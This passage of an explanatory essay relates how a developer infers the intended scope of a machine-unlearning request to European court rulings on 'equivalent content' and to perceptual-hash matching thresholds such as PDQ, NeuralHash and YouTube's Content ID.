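An example from outside a candidate scope changes that candidate's probability much more than another example from inside it. If the fourth pair in the forget set concerns the shuttle's first flight, the posterior probability that the scope is only the disaster falls to zero. If the fourth pair concerns Columbia, it rules out both the disaster and the shuttle as the scope, and the developer has to consider a broader category such as shuttle accidents.

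Examples of what to keep, by contrast, rule scopes out. Xu and Tenenbaum propose giving zero likelihood to any category that contains a negative example, which is an object the word doesn't apply to. If one Dalmatian is called a fep and one Labrador isn't a fep, "fep" can't mean "dog". In the same way, a single instruction to keep the shuttle's first flight rules out the whole shuttle as the scope of forgetting, even if the prior favoured it by 1,000 to 1. It also rules out the history of spaceflight and every other scope that includes the flight.

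The choice of which example to keep matters a great deal, however. Keeping the first flight doesn't rule out forgetting all shuttle accidents, because that flight had no accident. To rule that out, the developer needs an instruction to keep the Columbia accident. Neither instruction helps to decide whether the model should forget the whole disaster or only the three listed facts. For that, the developer needs to know whether the model should keep something like the booster seal. Keeping a passage about gardening would rule out only scopes that nobody had considered, and the general text that developers often use as a retain set is mostly like this.

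Giving a category zero likelihood also assumes that labels are never wrong. Suppose instead that 1% of "keep" labels and 1% of "forget" labels are wrong. An instruction to keep the first flight is then 99 times as likely if the flight is out of scope as if it is in scope. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the shuttle would fall to about 10 to 1, and the developer would need a second keep example to reverse them.

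A description can narrow the scope just as an example can. Xu and Tenenbaum treat the remark that a Dalmatian is "a kind of dog" as a constraint that rules out every meaning not contained in "dog". A requester who adds "only the accident, not the shuttle's other flights" would spare the developer most of the calculation needed to infer the scope.

### When the examples are not a random sample

The size principle holds only if the examples are random draws from the category. Xu and Tenenbaum summarize a separate 2007 study in which they tested whether people take this into account. In one condition, the experimenter chose three similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she chose only the first, then offered a sticker to any child who could point to two more. The children cautiously picked objects that looked like the first, so both groups ended up with almost the same examples.

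Children and adults applied the word only to very similar objects when the experimenter had chosen all three examples, but extended it to the wider kind when they had chosen two of the examples themselves. This was the right inference because the learners didn't know what the word meant, so their choices couldn't be a sample of feps. The likelihood is then the same for every category that contains the examples, and the factor (1/|h|)ⁿ disappears. In the Challenger request, the odds would then stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shuttle whether the developer received three disaster facts or all 25.

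People don't always follow the size principle. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested inferences about which things share a property. Participants followed it more often when random sampling was explicit, but even then not consistently.

The examples in a forget request are seldom a random sample of what the requester wants forgotten. A person who sees a chatbot reveal their home address will report the address, and may not know that the model can also produce their phone number. A safety team will probably start with the most harmful answers it has found. A developer who searches the training data for "Challenger disaster" will find facts about the disaster, even if the request is meant to cover everything about the shuttle. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes the requester's behaviour in the formal problem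 and relates it to how people might act when they can delete their data.

If the developer knows how the examples were found, the calculation can allow for it. Let w(x) be how easily a requester finds fact x. The chance of receiving it as an example is then

$$p(x\mid h)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{z\in h}w(z)}$$

Suppose each disaster fact is ten times easier to find than any other fact about the shuttle. If the scope is the disaster, the chance of receiving a particular disaster fact is still 10/250, or 1 in 25. If the scope is the whole shuttle, the chance is 10/475, or about 1 in 48, instead of 1 in 250. Each example now multiplies the odds in favor of the disaster by only 1.9 instead of 10. After three examples, the odds still favor the whole shuttle by about 146 to 1, and the developer would need 11 examples before the disaster became more likely. If the search can find only disaster facts, the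 factor is 1, and adding examples doesn't change the odds.

Keep examples don't depend on random sampling in this way. A correct instruction to keep the first flight rules out the whole shuttle as the intended scope of forgetting, however the requester came to think of that flight. So if a developer can ask the requester one more question, asking about a near neighbour is usually better than asking for another example of the target.

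### From inferring a scope to erasing it

Common erasure methods, such as gradient ascent, don't compare a narrow scope with a broad one. More random examples about the disaster would make a Bayesian learner think it less likely that the first flight is in scope. With gradient ascent, each new example further changes weights that may also support answers about the first flight, so a longer list can damage those answers more. Someone has to infer the scope separately and then use the forget and retain sets to impose it.

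A developer could ask a language model to help with that inference. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models follow the size principle. For example, given Austin, Dallas and Houston, people tend to think of Texas cities before US cities. In one task, the models saw up to four numbers from a computer program and had to decide whether the program would also produce another number. The task had 33 candidate rules, such as even numbers and powers of two. Another task used well-known cities and 18 categories.

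When the researchers asked the question directly, they found no strong sign of the size principle in either task. When the properties of each number or city were listed first, the models favoured the smaller category more often, and GPT-4o came close to human judgments on the numbers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may not need this help. Still, a developer could easily list the candidate scopes before asking a model to choose between them, and a human reviewer could then see the options too.

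Even a perfect inference from the examples would depend on the prior, which reflects what requesters usually want. In *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) treated the requester's intention as a separate part of the problem. They studied requests that come with only a few samples of the target data, when the training data are no longer available. Their method uses the model to reconstruct a substitute for the training data. It adjusts this substitute to suit the purpose of the request, such as plain removal, correcting wrong labels or protecting privacy, and then uses the result to update the model. The same few samples can therefore lead to different changes in the model.

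In their 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues call decisions about what a model should or shouldn't produce "inherently subjective and application-dependent". A developer who treats a forget set as a sample of something larger has to make such a decision and then find the rest of the data it covers. There are also theoretical limits to finding that data.

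## What courts mean by equivalent content

A court that finds a social media post defamatory can order the network to remove it. By then, other users may have copied the post, some with a few words changed. The court has one unlawful example and must decide how much other material its order should cover. In European law, the reworded versions are called equivalent content, and courts have argued for about ten years over what the term covers.

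### The Glawischnig-Piesczek case

The leading decision is *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Glawischnig-Piesczek chaired the Greens in the Austrian parliament. On 3 April 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the Greens' support for a minimum income for refugees. Facebook generated a preview with her photograph, and the user added a comment that called her corrupt and a traitor to her people. Any Facebook user could read the post.

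In July Glawischnig-Piesczek asked Facebook to delete the comment, and when it didn't, she sued. On 7 December 2016 the Commercial Court in Vienna ordered Facebook to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the same assertions, whether word for word or in words of equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the original post, but only in Austria. The appeal court upheld the ban on identical wording but required Facebook to remove equivalent versions only after she or somebody else had told it about them.

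Both sides appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court. Its case law supported the broader order, because Facebook already knew of one violation and that violation showed the risk of more. But the judges weren't sure that EU law allowed it. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting provider (a company that stores what its users post) isn't liable for unlawful content it doesn't know about. Article 15 also forbids member states to impose on such a company a general duty to monitor what it stores. An order to find every rewording of a comment could easily amount to such a duty, so the Supreme Court referred the question to the CJEU.

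The CJEU answered on 3 October 2019. The directive rules out general monitoring but allows monitoring "in a specific case", and a post that a court has examined and declared illegal is such a case. National courts may therefore order a host to remove identical or equivalent content, whoever posted it. For equivalent content, the order must limit what the host has to look for.

### The test for equivalence

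The CJEU describes equivalent content as content whose message "remains essentially unchanged". It reasons that a defamatory statement is unlawful because of its message rather than its particular wording. If a court bans the claim that a politician takes bribes, the ban can also cover a post alleging that she accepts money for her votes. A post accusing her of tax evasion makes a new allegation, however similar its tone, so she would have to sue again.

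The order must also identify specific elements that the equivalent posts contain. The CJEU's examples are the name of the person concerned, the circumstances in which the court found the violation, and "equivalent content to that which was declared to be illegal". The last example is circular, since the elements are supposed to identify equivalent content, and it is hard to see how a host would search for circumstances. In practice the name probably matters most, because it gives the host something to search for and excludes the same insult aimed at anyone else. But a post that uses only a nickname may fall outside the order even if every reader knows whom it means.

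Finally, the wording must not differ so much that the host has to carry out an "independent assessment" of the content. The CJEU assumes that the host can use automated search tools, which keeps the host's burden acceptable. The condition also protects users, because a judge has already ruled the original message unlawful and the company doesn't get to decide which further statements are unlawful.

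Recognizing that two differently worded sentences carry the same message also takes some assessment. "Independent assessment" could mean judging afresh whether a statement is unlawful, in which case a moderator who only compares meanings would stay within the test. It could also mean any human judgment about the content, and then a host would only have to remove what software can match. On the second reading, an order covers more as software improves. Current language models compare meanings much better than programs did in 2019, so an order with the same wording could cover many more posts today. The CJEU didn't say which reading it intended, and seven years later a German court asked it a question on much the same point.

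### Limiting the search by author

Four months before the judgment, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had recommended a narrower rule. Advocates General advise the CJEU, and the judges follow them more often than not. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Szpunar would have let courts order a host to search all users' posts for identical content, but only the original user's posts for equivalent content. He thought searching all users' posts for equivalent content would threaten freedom of expression and require expensive technology.

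A host could apply this rule easily, since it knows which posts belong to which account. The rule works well against one person who keeps rephrasing the same insult, but it does little against a rumour, because hundreds of people may each change a word and the victim would have to report every version. The CJEU went further because it held that, if orders did not cover equivalent content, people could easily get round them by posting barely different messages, and the victim might have to bring one case after another.

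Facebook and digital rights activists heavily criticized the judgment, calling equivalent content "a vague concept" that could lead to severe restrictions on expression (Chochon, 2019, *Facebook can be compelled to track illegal content worldwide*). Others welcomed the decision because it didn't oblige hosts to monitor everything.

The critics have a point about vagueness, because a host may have to pay a penalty if it leaves a banned post online but usually faces no consequences if it deletes a lawful one. A cautious company will therefore delete when in doubt, and many lawful posts will look doubtful to a program. A newspaper report on the judgment, a friend's denial and the victim's own complaint may all contain her name and the insult. None conveys the unlawful message, so none is equivalent in the CJEU's sense, but a search for the name and the key phrase will find all three. The judgment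 doesn't require the host to notify the users whose posts it removes or to hear their complaints.

The objection about repeated lawsuits is still strong, and reporting each copy, as critics prefer, doesn't answer it. A more exact order is probably the better response to vagueness, but it wouldn't settle how far the order should reach geographically. The CJEU held that the directive doesn't prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. Before the judgment, Facebook had warned that one country could restrict speech in others this way, and Mondaq describes a fear that repressive governments would take advantage of it.

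### The German same-core rule

German courts had dealt with rewording long before social networks existed. Under their same-core rule, an injunction against a statement also covers variations that keep the features that made the original unlawful. If a court forbids a company from advertising "the cheapest phone tariff in Germany", the company can't switch to "no German phone tariff costs less". Otherwise its competitors would need a new judgment each time it reworded the claim.

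The rule has limits because the penalties are severe. Anyone who breaches a German injunction risks a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months for each violation. It would be unfair to punish people for statements whose substance the court never considered, so the core has to be apparent from the judgment.

In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused to extend bans on press photographs to similar photographs. Whether a newspaper may print someone's picture depends on the accompanying report and on the public's interest in it, and a court has to weigh these again for each publication. The same-core rule therefore suits statements that are unlawful in any context, such as a false factual claim, but not material whose lawfulness depends on context.

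Courts also developed the rule for people and companies that had made the unlawful statement themselves, and who therefore know what they said and can avoid repeating it. A social network would have to find other people's variations of the statement among billions of posts, and German courts have not yet settled whether the rule requires this.

### Künast v Meta

The case that should settle what counts as equivalent content began with a television discussion in 2010. The author Thilo Sarrazin misstated the surname of another guest, the politician Aygül Özkan. Renate Künast, a Green politician, told him that integration starts with you, as a German, remembering her name. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) traces a false quotation to this remark. By 2015 Facebook users were sharing a picture of Künast captioned "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish", which she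 had never said. In German the real sentence and the false one begin with the same eight words.

Künast reported several copies to Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta deleted those but left up the many copies at other addresses. In April 2021 she sued, with support from HateAid, an organization that helps victims of online abuse. A year later the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered Meta to find and delete the meme in all its variants and awarded her €10,000. According to the agency report *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook* (Unternehmen-Heute), she didn't have to supply the address of each variant with the same core. The order reproduced the meme and covered whatever was "identical and similar in essence", as translated in Etteldorf (2025), *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks’ liability for memes*.

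Meta argued that this wording was too vague, that no technology could carry it out, and that such broad filtering would block lawful posts. According to HateAid's *Letzte Instanz BGH* (2025), a press release from the claimant's side, the court answered the technical objection by citing new possibilities in artificial intelligence and image recognition. But Unternehmen-Heute reports that the comparison can't be done by automation alone, and that Meta says it would need human moderators. If that is right, the Frankfurt order meets the CJEU's test only if a moderator can compare two memes without making an independent assessment.

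Many comparisons would be easy, such as the same picture and sentence in a different size, but others need more care. Künast posted a correction on Facebook in 2015, and the fact-checkers at Correctiv have written about the false quotation several times. A correction has to mention the false sentence to deny it, so a program that searches for the sentence would find the corrections too. A program that looks for similar wording might also find the genuine remark from 2010. In erasure terms, the corrections and the genuine remark are near neighbours, and the order can exclude them only if it covers the claim that Künast said the sentence, not the sentence itself.

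The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court largely upheld the ruling in January 2024 but cancelled the €10,000. In March 2025 the same court was more specific about variants, in a case that the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen brought over fake advertising videos. Its examples were content with the same text and images but a different resolution, crop, colour filter or frame, and images with an added caption that didn't change the meaning. A moderator or a program could work from this list, but it covers changes in presentation and gives little help with a reworded quotation.

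The Federal Court of Justice heard Meta's appeal in the Künast case in February 2025. It then suspended the proceedings to wait for the CJEU's decision on Russmedia, the operator of an online marketplace in Romania.

### What the Russmedia ruling changed

Somebody had posted an advertisement for sexual services on Russmedia's marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number without her knowledge. Russmedia removed it when she complained, but it had already spread to other websites. On 2 December 2025 the CJEU held that Russmedia shared responsibility for her data under the General Data Protection Regulation. Loschelder's *Plattformbetreiber können datenschutzrechtlich verantwortlich sein* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, sets out the duties that follow for advertisements with sensitive data, such as information about a person's health. Before publication the operator must check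 whether an advertisement contains such data and whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person concerned has consented or another legal ground applies. It must also take measures against the copying of such advertisements to other sites, a duty that Szpunar, again the Advocate General, had advised against.

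An operator with these duties can't avoid them by invoking the e-Commerce Directive's exemption for hosts. Hamburg's data protection authority also stresses this in its guidance (HmbBfDI, 2026).

The ruling sets the scope by naming a category of data and doesn't define what makes one post equivalent to another. The operator therefore needs no earlier unlawful advertisement for comparison, and no one has to infer the scope from one example. But the operator has to examine each advertisement on its merits, which is the kind of work that the test in Glawischnig-Piesczek was meant to spare hosts.

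Loschelder doubts that all of this applies to Facebook. Russmedia had reserved broad rights to copy, alter and pass on its customers' advertisements, and it let people advertise anonymously, whereas the Künast case concerns ordinary posts on a social network. The Federal Court of Justice evidently also thought the matter open. On 27 October 2026 it suspended the case a second time and sent the CJEU questions on six points. It asked whether a network without editorial control over its users' posts is fully responsible under data protection law and whether the exemption for hosts still protects it. It also asked whether a host need only check similar content automatically or must also have people judge independently whether that content is unlawful.

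Künast therefore still has no final judgment, more than five years after she sued. Nicolaus reports that at the October hearing she said a private individual can't hire 30 people to search the world for posts with the same meaning. According to HateAid, Meta holds that victims should find and report the posts themselves. Someone has to search in either case, and Meta at least has access to all the posts.

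### Identical images and copyrighted works

The United States has chosen a much narrower rule for one kind of content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced the Act's removal duties since 19 May 2026. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Platforms can find such copies with hashing, which computes a short code from each file. Read literally, "identical" excludes cropped or mirrored versions, which do the victim the same harm.

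One argument for the narrow wording is that no judge looks at the image first. In Austria, a court had examined the comment before Facebook had to look for equivalents, while under the American law a request from a private person is enough. If that request is mistaken or dishonest, the narrow wording limits the wrongful removal to one image and its copies. The Act still gives platforms a reason to remove too much, because it protects them from lawsuits over good-faith removals even when the image was lawful.

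Copyright law has led to a similar dispute in Europe. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large sharing platforms such as YouTube are liable for their users' infringements unless they meet several conditions. When a rightholder reports an infringing upload, the platform must remove it and make its best efforts to prevent future uploads of the same work. Lawyers call this a stay-down duty. But the directive also protects quotation, criticism and parody, and a parody may use the same seconds of film as a pirated copy.

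Poland asked the CJEU to annul the central parts of the article, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads automatically and that filters would block lawful speech. In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided on 26 April 2022, the CJEU upheld the article but interpreted it narrowly. A filter that doesn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Borrowing from *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the CJEU added that platforms can't be required to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Where a filter can't tell a parody from a pirated copy, the CJEU thus accepts that some infringing uploads will stay online until a rightholder reports them, rather than have lawful ones blocked.

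### False statements in AI search overviews

In these cases users had written or uploaded the unlawful content. In a ruling of 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), dealt with false statements that an AI system had generated. A publishing house and its subsidiary had objected to the AI overviews that Google displays above its search results. When a user typed the company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered that there were signs of fraud and listed typical methods. It had confused the publishers with other businesses. The source it displayed first, a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, didn't mention the publishers.

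Google argued that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. The court disagreed because the overview organized the material in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so the exemption for hosts didn't apply. The judges also thought it reasonable to expect Google to check an overview against the pages it draws on, at least after a complaint.

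The order lists the claims that Google must not repeat, eight about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. They include claims that the companies lure customers into unwanted subscriptions, keep demanding money from customers who have already paid, and often change names to avoid identification. The order adds that the ban covers these claims "as shown below" in AI overviews, and reproduces the overviews in question, which show how the claims appeared in context.

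Google objected that the order was too indefinite because it named neither the search terms nor the underlying information. The court replied that the claims and the reproduced overviews identified the forbidden statements well enough, and that the exact search query wasn't needed to determine the order's scope. When a system composes a new answer each time, a ban limited to one query could let a slightly different question bring back the same false claim.

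By the time of the hearing, Google was showing a different overview, which expressly warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary, but the court granted it anyway. Keywords are again a poor guide to scope here, because the new overview mentions both the publisher and the dubious business, as the old one did, but conveys the opposite message.

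Under the same-core rule, the ban should also cover an overview that makes one of the listed claims in different words. It probably wouldn't cover a new false claim, such as that the publisher had evaded taxes. The publisher would have to go back to court for that, even if the same confusion between companies had caused it.

### What carries over to a trained model

A developer could write an erasure request like the Munich court's order, listing the claims that the model should no longer produce and attaching some of its actual outputs, without limiting the request to particular prompts. For the three question-and-answer pairs about the Challenger disaster, the list might include any statement of how long after liftoff the shuttle broke up. This would cover paraphrases and reversed questions. It would not cover the failed booster seal, which is a different message, or Columbia, which is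 a different shuttle. Someone who wants the whole disaster erased would have to write that, so the developer would no longer need to infer the intended scope from three examples.

The "no independent assessment" condition also suggests a check on such a request. The developer can give the request and some model outputs to reviewers who have never spoken to the requester, and ask which outputs the request covers. If the reviewers often disagree, the request needs more detail. A broad request can pass this check as easily as a narrow one, since most people can tell whether a sentence is about the Challenger disaster. A request about "dangerous virology" would do worse, because reviewers would have to judge for themselves how dangerous each statement is.

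The requirement that the message be essentially unchanged carries over less well. It works for false claims about a person but is too narrow for dangerous knowledge, because two methods of making the same weapon are different messages but equally harmful.

Facebook can carry out an order by searching its stored posts for Künast's name, deleting those that match and leaving every other post unchanged. A developer can't search a language model this way, but can only ask it questions and read the answers, and can't try every question a user might ask. Training the model not to produce the false quotation could also make it less likely to produce the real one, because the two start with the same eight words. If the model forgets the false quotation completely, it can't tell a user that Künast never said it. A request should therefore specify whether the model must still be able to correct the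 claim.

A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it would be closer to what a host does. But it leaves the information in the model's weights, and it may miss facts that a user can work out from several harmless answers. If the model can still state that Challenger lifted off at 11:38:00 and broke up at 11:39:13, a user can ask for the two times separately and subtract to get 73 seconds, even though neither answer is equivalent to that figure.

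## How content matching systems set a similarity threshold

A court can describe equivalent content in words, but a program that checks every upload to a large platform needs a rule it can compute. Matching systems usually measure the distance between a new item and each item on a list of known content, and treat two items as the same if the distance is no greater than a set limit, called the matching threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much an unreported item can differ from a known one and still count as a match.

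### What each method counts as the same

Platforms can use a code called an exact hash to find identical copies under the Take It Down Act. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different code, so accidental false matches practically never happen. But a picture stops matching once someone's phone saves it in another format, even if both versions look the same. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) write in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that each time the software fails to recognize a copy of an abusive image, a police officer has to look at the image again.

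A perceptual hash is a code for how a picture looks. Two versions of one picture get similar codes, so software can recognize a copy after compression or resizing. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that software can compare these codes without the original picture. Facebook uses them to recognize copies of terrorist propaganda that it has already identified and removed.

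Neural networks can match more loosely still. Some turn each picture into a long list of numbers, called a descriptor, and measure the distance between two lists. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, warn that general-purpose descriptors reflect what a picture shows, so they may match two different photographs of the same object. A classifier estimates whether a picture belongs to a category, such as pictures of weapons, without comparing it to a known picture, so it can flag one that is unlike any reported before.

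For the Challenger request, the equivalent of an exact hash would cover only the three question-and-answer pairs as written. The equivalent of a perceptual hash would also cover close paraphrases, and that of a classifier would cover everything about the disaster, including the booster seal.

### How PDQ compares two pictures

PDQ, the perceptual hash that Meta uses, turns a picture into 256 bits. The software first reduces the picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values, which discards colour and fine detail. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture. The software keeps 256 numbers that measure the strength of the broader patterns, finds their median, and records each number as 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise. It also computes a quality score to identify pictures that are too uniform to give a useful hash,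 such as a photograph of a blank wall.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|a_i-b_i|,\qquad \text{match if } d(a,b)\le T$$

Here a_i and b_i are the bits of the two codes and T is the matching threshold. For example, the eight-bit codes 10110100 and 10011100 differ in the third and fifth places, so their distance is 2.

According to Dalins and colleagues, PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less enough for a confident match. A version for video uses 31. The two limits nearly always give the same matches because distances are normally even. The median splits the 256 numbers in half, so a code normally has 128 ones, and two codes with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places.

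Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations of child exploitation. After they changed the file format, 94.85% of the images kept the same code, and 99.96% stayed within the threshold of 30. PDQ did much worse when edits changed the picture itself. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited product photographs in many ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 registered pictures. They set each method's threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons with an unregistered picture gave a false match. PDQ found 49.5% of the edited copies, and the best learned descriptor found 75.5%.

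### Where false matches come from

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The PDQ codes differed by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Codes made of 256 random bits would also differ by 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so PDQ codes for unrelated pictures differ about as much as random codes would. A threshold of 30 bits is about 12 standard deviations below the average. If the distances followed a bell curve, two unrelated pictures would essentially never come that close.

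Yet the closest pair in about 50 million comparisons differed in only 10 bits. Since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates, the pair may have been two versions of one photograph. Unrelated pictures can also be close if they share a simple layout. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, gives examples for pHash, an older 64-bit hash that inspired PDQ. pHash put pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug at a distance of 1 bit because each showed a small object on a plain background.

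In a product catalogue, most false matches may come from products that really do look alike. The catalogue that Kazempourradi and colleagues used shows the same artwork on cases for different phones and the same ring with different stones. In their main test, they removed these near-copies from the comparison. When they left them in and counted each product as a separate item, they needed a much stricter threshold to keep false matches at the same level, and the share of edited copies that PDQ found fell from 49.5% to 21.4%. Every other method had a similar or larger drop.

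They also tried a second check, which looked for matching local details in the two pictures. It removed some false matches but gave no improvement when they held the number of false matches constant, because the near-copies shared those details too. However good the software is, someone has to decide whether two phone cases with the same artwork count as one item, just as someone has to decide whether a request about Challenger also covers Columbia.

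*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, an evaluation of Microsoft's image hash, leaves the choice of threshold to the organizations that use the hash, since a looser threshold finds more copies but also produces more false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this tradeoff for PDQ with the second check in place. A looser threshold raised the share of copies found from 48.1% to 55.9%, but it also raised the number of false matches from 134 to 2,565 among 26,820 searches for pictures that weren't in the registry.

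### Why rare targets produce many false matches

A very low false-match rate can still produce a large share of wrong matches. As a hypothetical example, suppose people upload 500 million pictures to a platform each day, and 1,000 of them are copies of known unlawful images. If the system finds 95% of the copies (its recall) and wrongly matches one in a million of the other pictures, it makes 950 correct matches and 500 false ones, so about a third of its matches are wrong.

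The share of matches that are wrong depends on how rare copies are. If 100,000 of the uploads were copies, the same system would make 95,000 correct matches and about 500 false ones, so about one match in 200 would be wrong. A reviewer can't work out this share from the false-match rate alone.

Changing the threshold changes both kinds of error. The figures for the strict and loose settings here are also invented:

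| Threshold | False-match rate | Recall | Copies found | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 10 million | 80% | 800 | 50 | 6% |
| Original | 1 in a million | 95% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| Loose | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 990 | 5,000 | 83% |

The loose setting finds 40 more copies than the original setting but adds 4,500 false matches. Switching to it is worthwhile only if missing one copy does more harm than about 112 false matches.

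These rates are per upload, but the software compares every upload with every item on the list. If the list has N items and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the expected number of false matches per upload is

$$N\times p$$

With the registry of 98,985 pictures and p at one in ten million, this gives about 0.0099. PDQ's result is close, with 267 false matches in 26,820 searches, or 0.00996 per search. To reach one in a million per upload with a list of a million images, p would have to be one in a trillion. Kazempourradi and colleagues could not measure even one in a billion with their data. Short codes may not allow such a strict setting, since the 64-bit pHash would have needed a distance threshold below zero even at one in 100 million.

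A longer list therefore produces more false matches even if nobody changes the threshold. A platform that doubles its list has to halve p to keep the number of false matches the same, and will then miss more copies.

### Apple's match-count rule

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash, a learned perceptual hash, to check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple planned to encrypt the results so that its staff could not read them until an account had about 30 matches. A reviewer would then look at the matched pictures before Apple reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

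The reason for waiting is easy to calculate. Suppose someone stores 100,000 innocent photos and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is λ = 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least m false matches is approximately

$$\Pr(K\ge m)\;\approx\;\frac{\lambda^{m}e^{-\lambda}}{m!}\qquad(\lambda\ \text{small})$$

The chance of at least one false match is nearly 10%, which would be far too high if a single match led to a report. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, and the chance of 30 or more is around 3 in 10⁶³.

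The assumption of independence is weak, however. People often take dozens of nearly identical photos of one scene, and if one of them matches by mistake, many of the others probably will too. Someone who photographs birds against a plain sky could have hundreds of pictures with the kind of layout that confused pHash. For that person, the chance of 30 false matches might be closer to the chance of a single one, in which case human review would be the main protection.

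The rule also misses accounts with few illegal images. If the system recognizes 95% of copies, an account with exactly 30 known images reaches 30 matches only about 21% of the time, and one with 20 never does. Apple could accept this because it was looking for collections. The rule wouldn't suit a case like Künast's, in which many users may each post a false quotation once.

Counting matches also doesn't help if the list itself is wrong. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview by the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists among the technology's limitations the need to trust databases that outsiders can hardly examine. Critics of Apple's plan feared that governments would demand that political material be added to the list. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

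### What YouTube's disputes reveal

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files that approved rightsholders supply. A match can lead to a claim without human involvement. The rightsholder chooses whether the claim blocks the video, sends them its advertising revenue or only tracks its viewers.

An uploader can dispute a claim, and the claimant then has 30 days to release or reinstate it. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to release the claim or file a formal copyright removal request. The claimant therefore judges both the dispute and the appeal. A court becomes involved only if the uploader contests the formal request and the claimant sues.

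TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* cites YouTube's transparency report for that year, which lists 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of the disputes, about 8.7 million, and 75% of the appeals that followed.

The low dispute rate doesn't prove that the other 99.49% of claims were right, because the published figures are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim. If 0.5% of all claims were wrong, the 8.7 million successful disputes would mean that about 69% of the people affected disputed and won. If 5% were wrong, or 125 million claims, only about 7% did.

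Uploaders might leave a wrong claim alone for several reasons. In over 90% of claims in 2025, rightsholders chose to take the video's revenue and leave it online, so an uploader who earns little from it loses little. Some uploaders may not know that the law allows quotation or parody. Appealing is also risky, because losing can lead to a copyright strike, a penalty against the uploader's account. According to YouTube's report for the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed only 6% of the disputes they had lost, but they won 54% of appeals, including those made directly against a block.

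The success rate among disputes is no better as an estimate of the error rate across all claims. People are more likely to dispute claims that are obviously wrong, which pushes the rate up. YouTube also counts a dispute as successful if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, and some of those claims may have been valid.

Even the difference in dispute rates between manual and automated claims is hard to interpret. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The manual rate may be higher because rightsholders make more mistakes than the software, or because they use manual claims for difficult cases that the software didn't flag. To measure accuracy, YouTube would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones.

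### Why similarity can't settle context

Many wrong claims begin with a correct match. YouTube describes a news channel whose reference file was a broadcast that included NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID correctly recognized the footage in videos from other news channels and from NASA itself, and made claims against them. In another of YouTube's examples, a talk show supplies an episode that includes a film clip, and the filmmaker's official upload of the film receives a claim.

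A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped, because a licensed copy and a pirated copy can both be identical to the reference, and a rule that uses only distance treats them alike. A critic's perfect-quality excerpt may even be closer to the original than a blurred pirated copy, so tightening the threshold would let the pirated copy through first. The same problem arises when a news report shows an extremist video to explain an attack.

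The missing information lies outside the two files. A licence is an agreement between companies, and whether a clip is a parody depends on how the rest of the video uses it. YouTube says it can't determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a valid licence. Uploaders can supply such facts by filing a dispute, so Content ID needs a dispute procedure even if its matching never makes a technical mistake.

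### How a weight update differs

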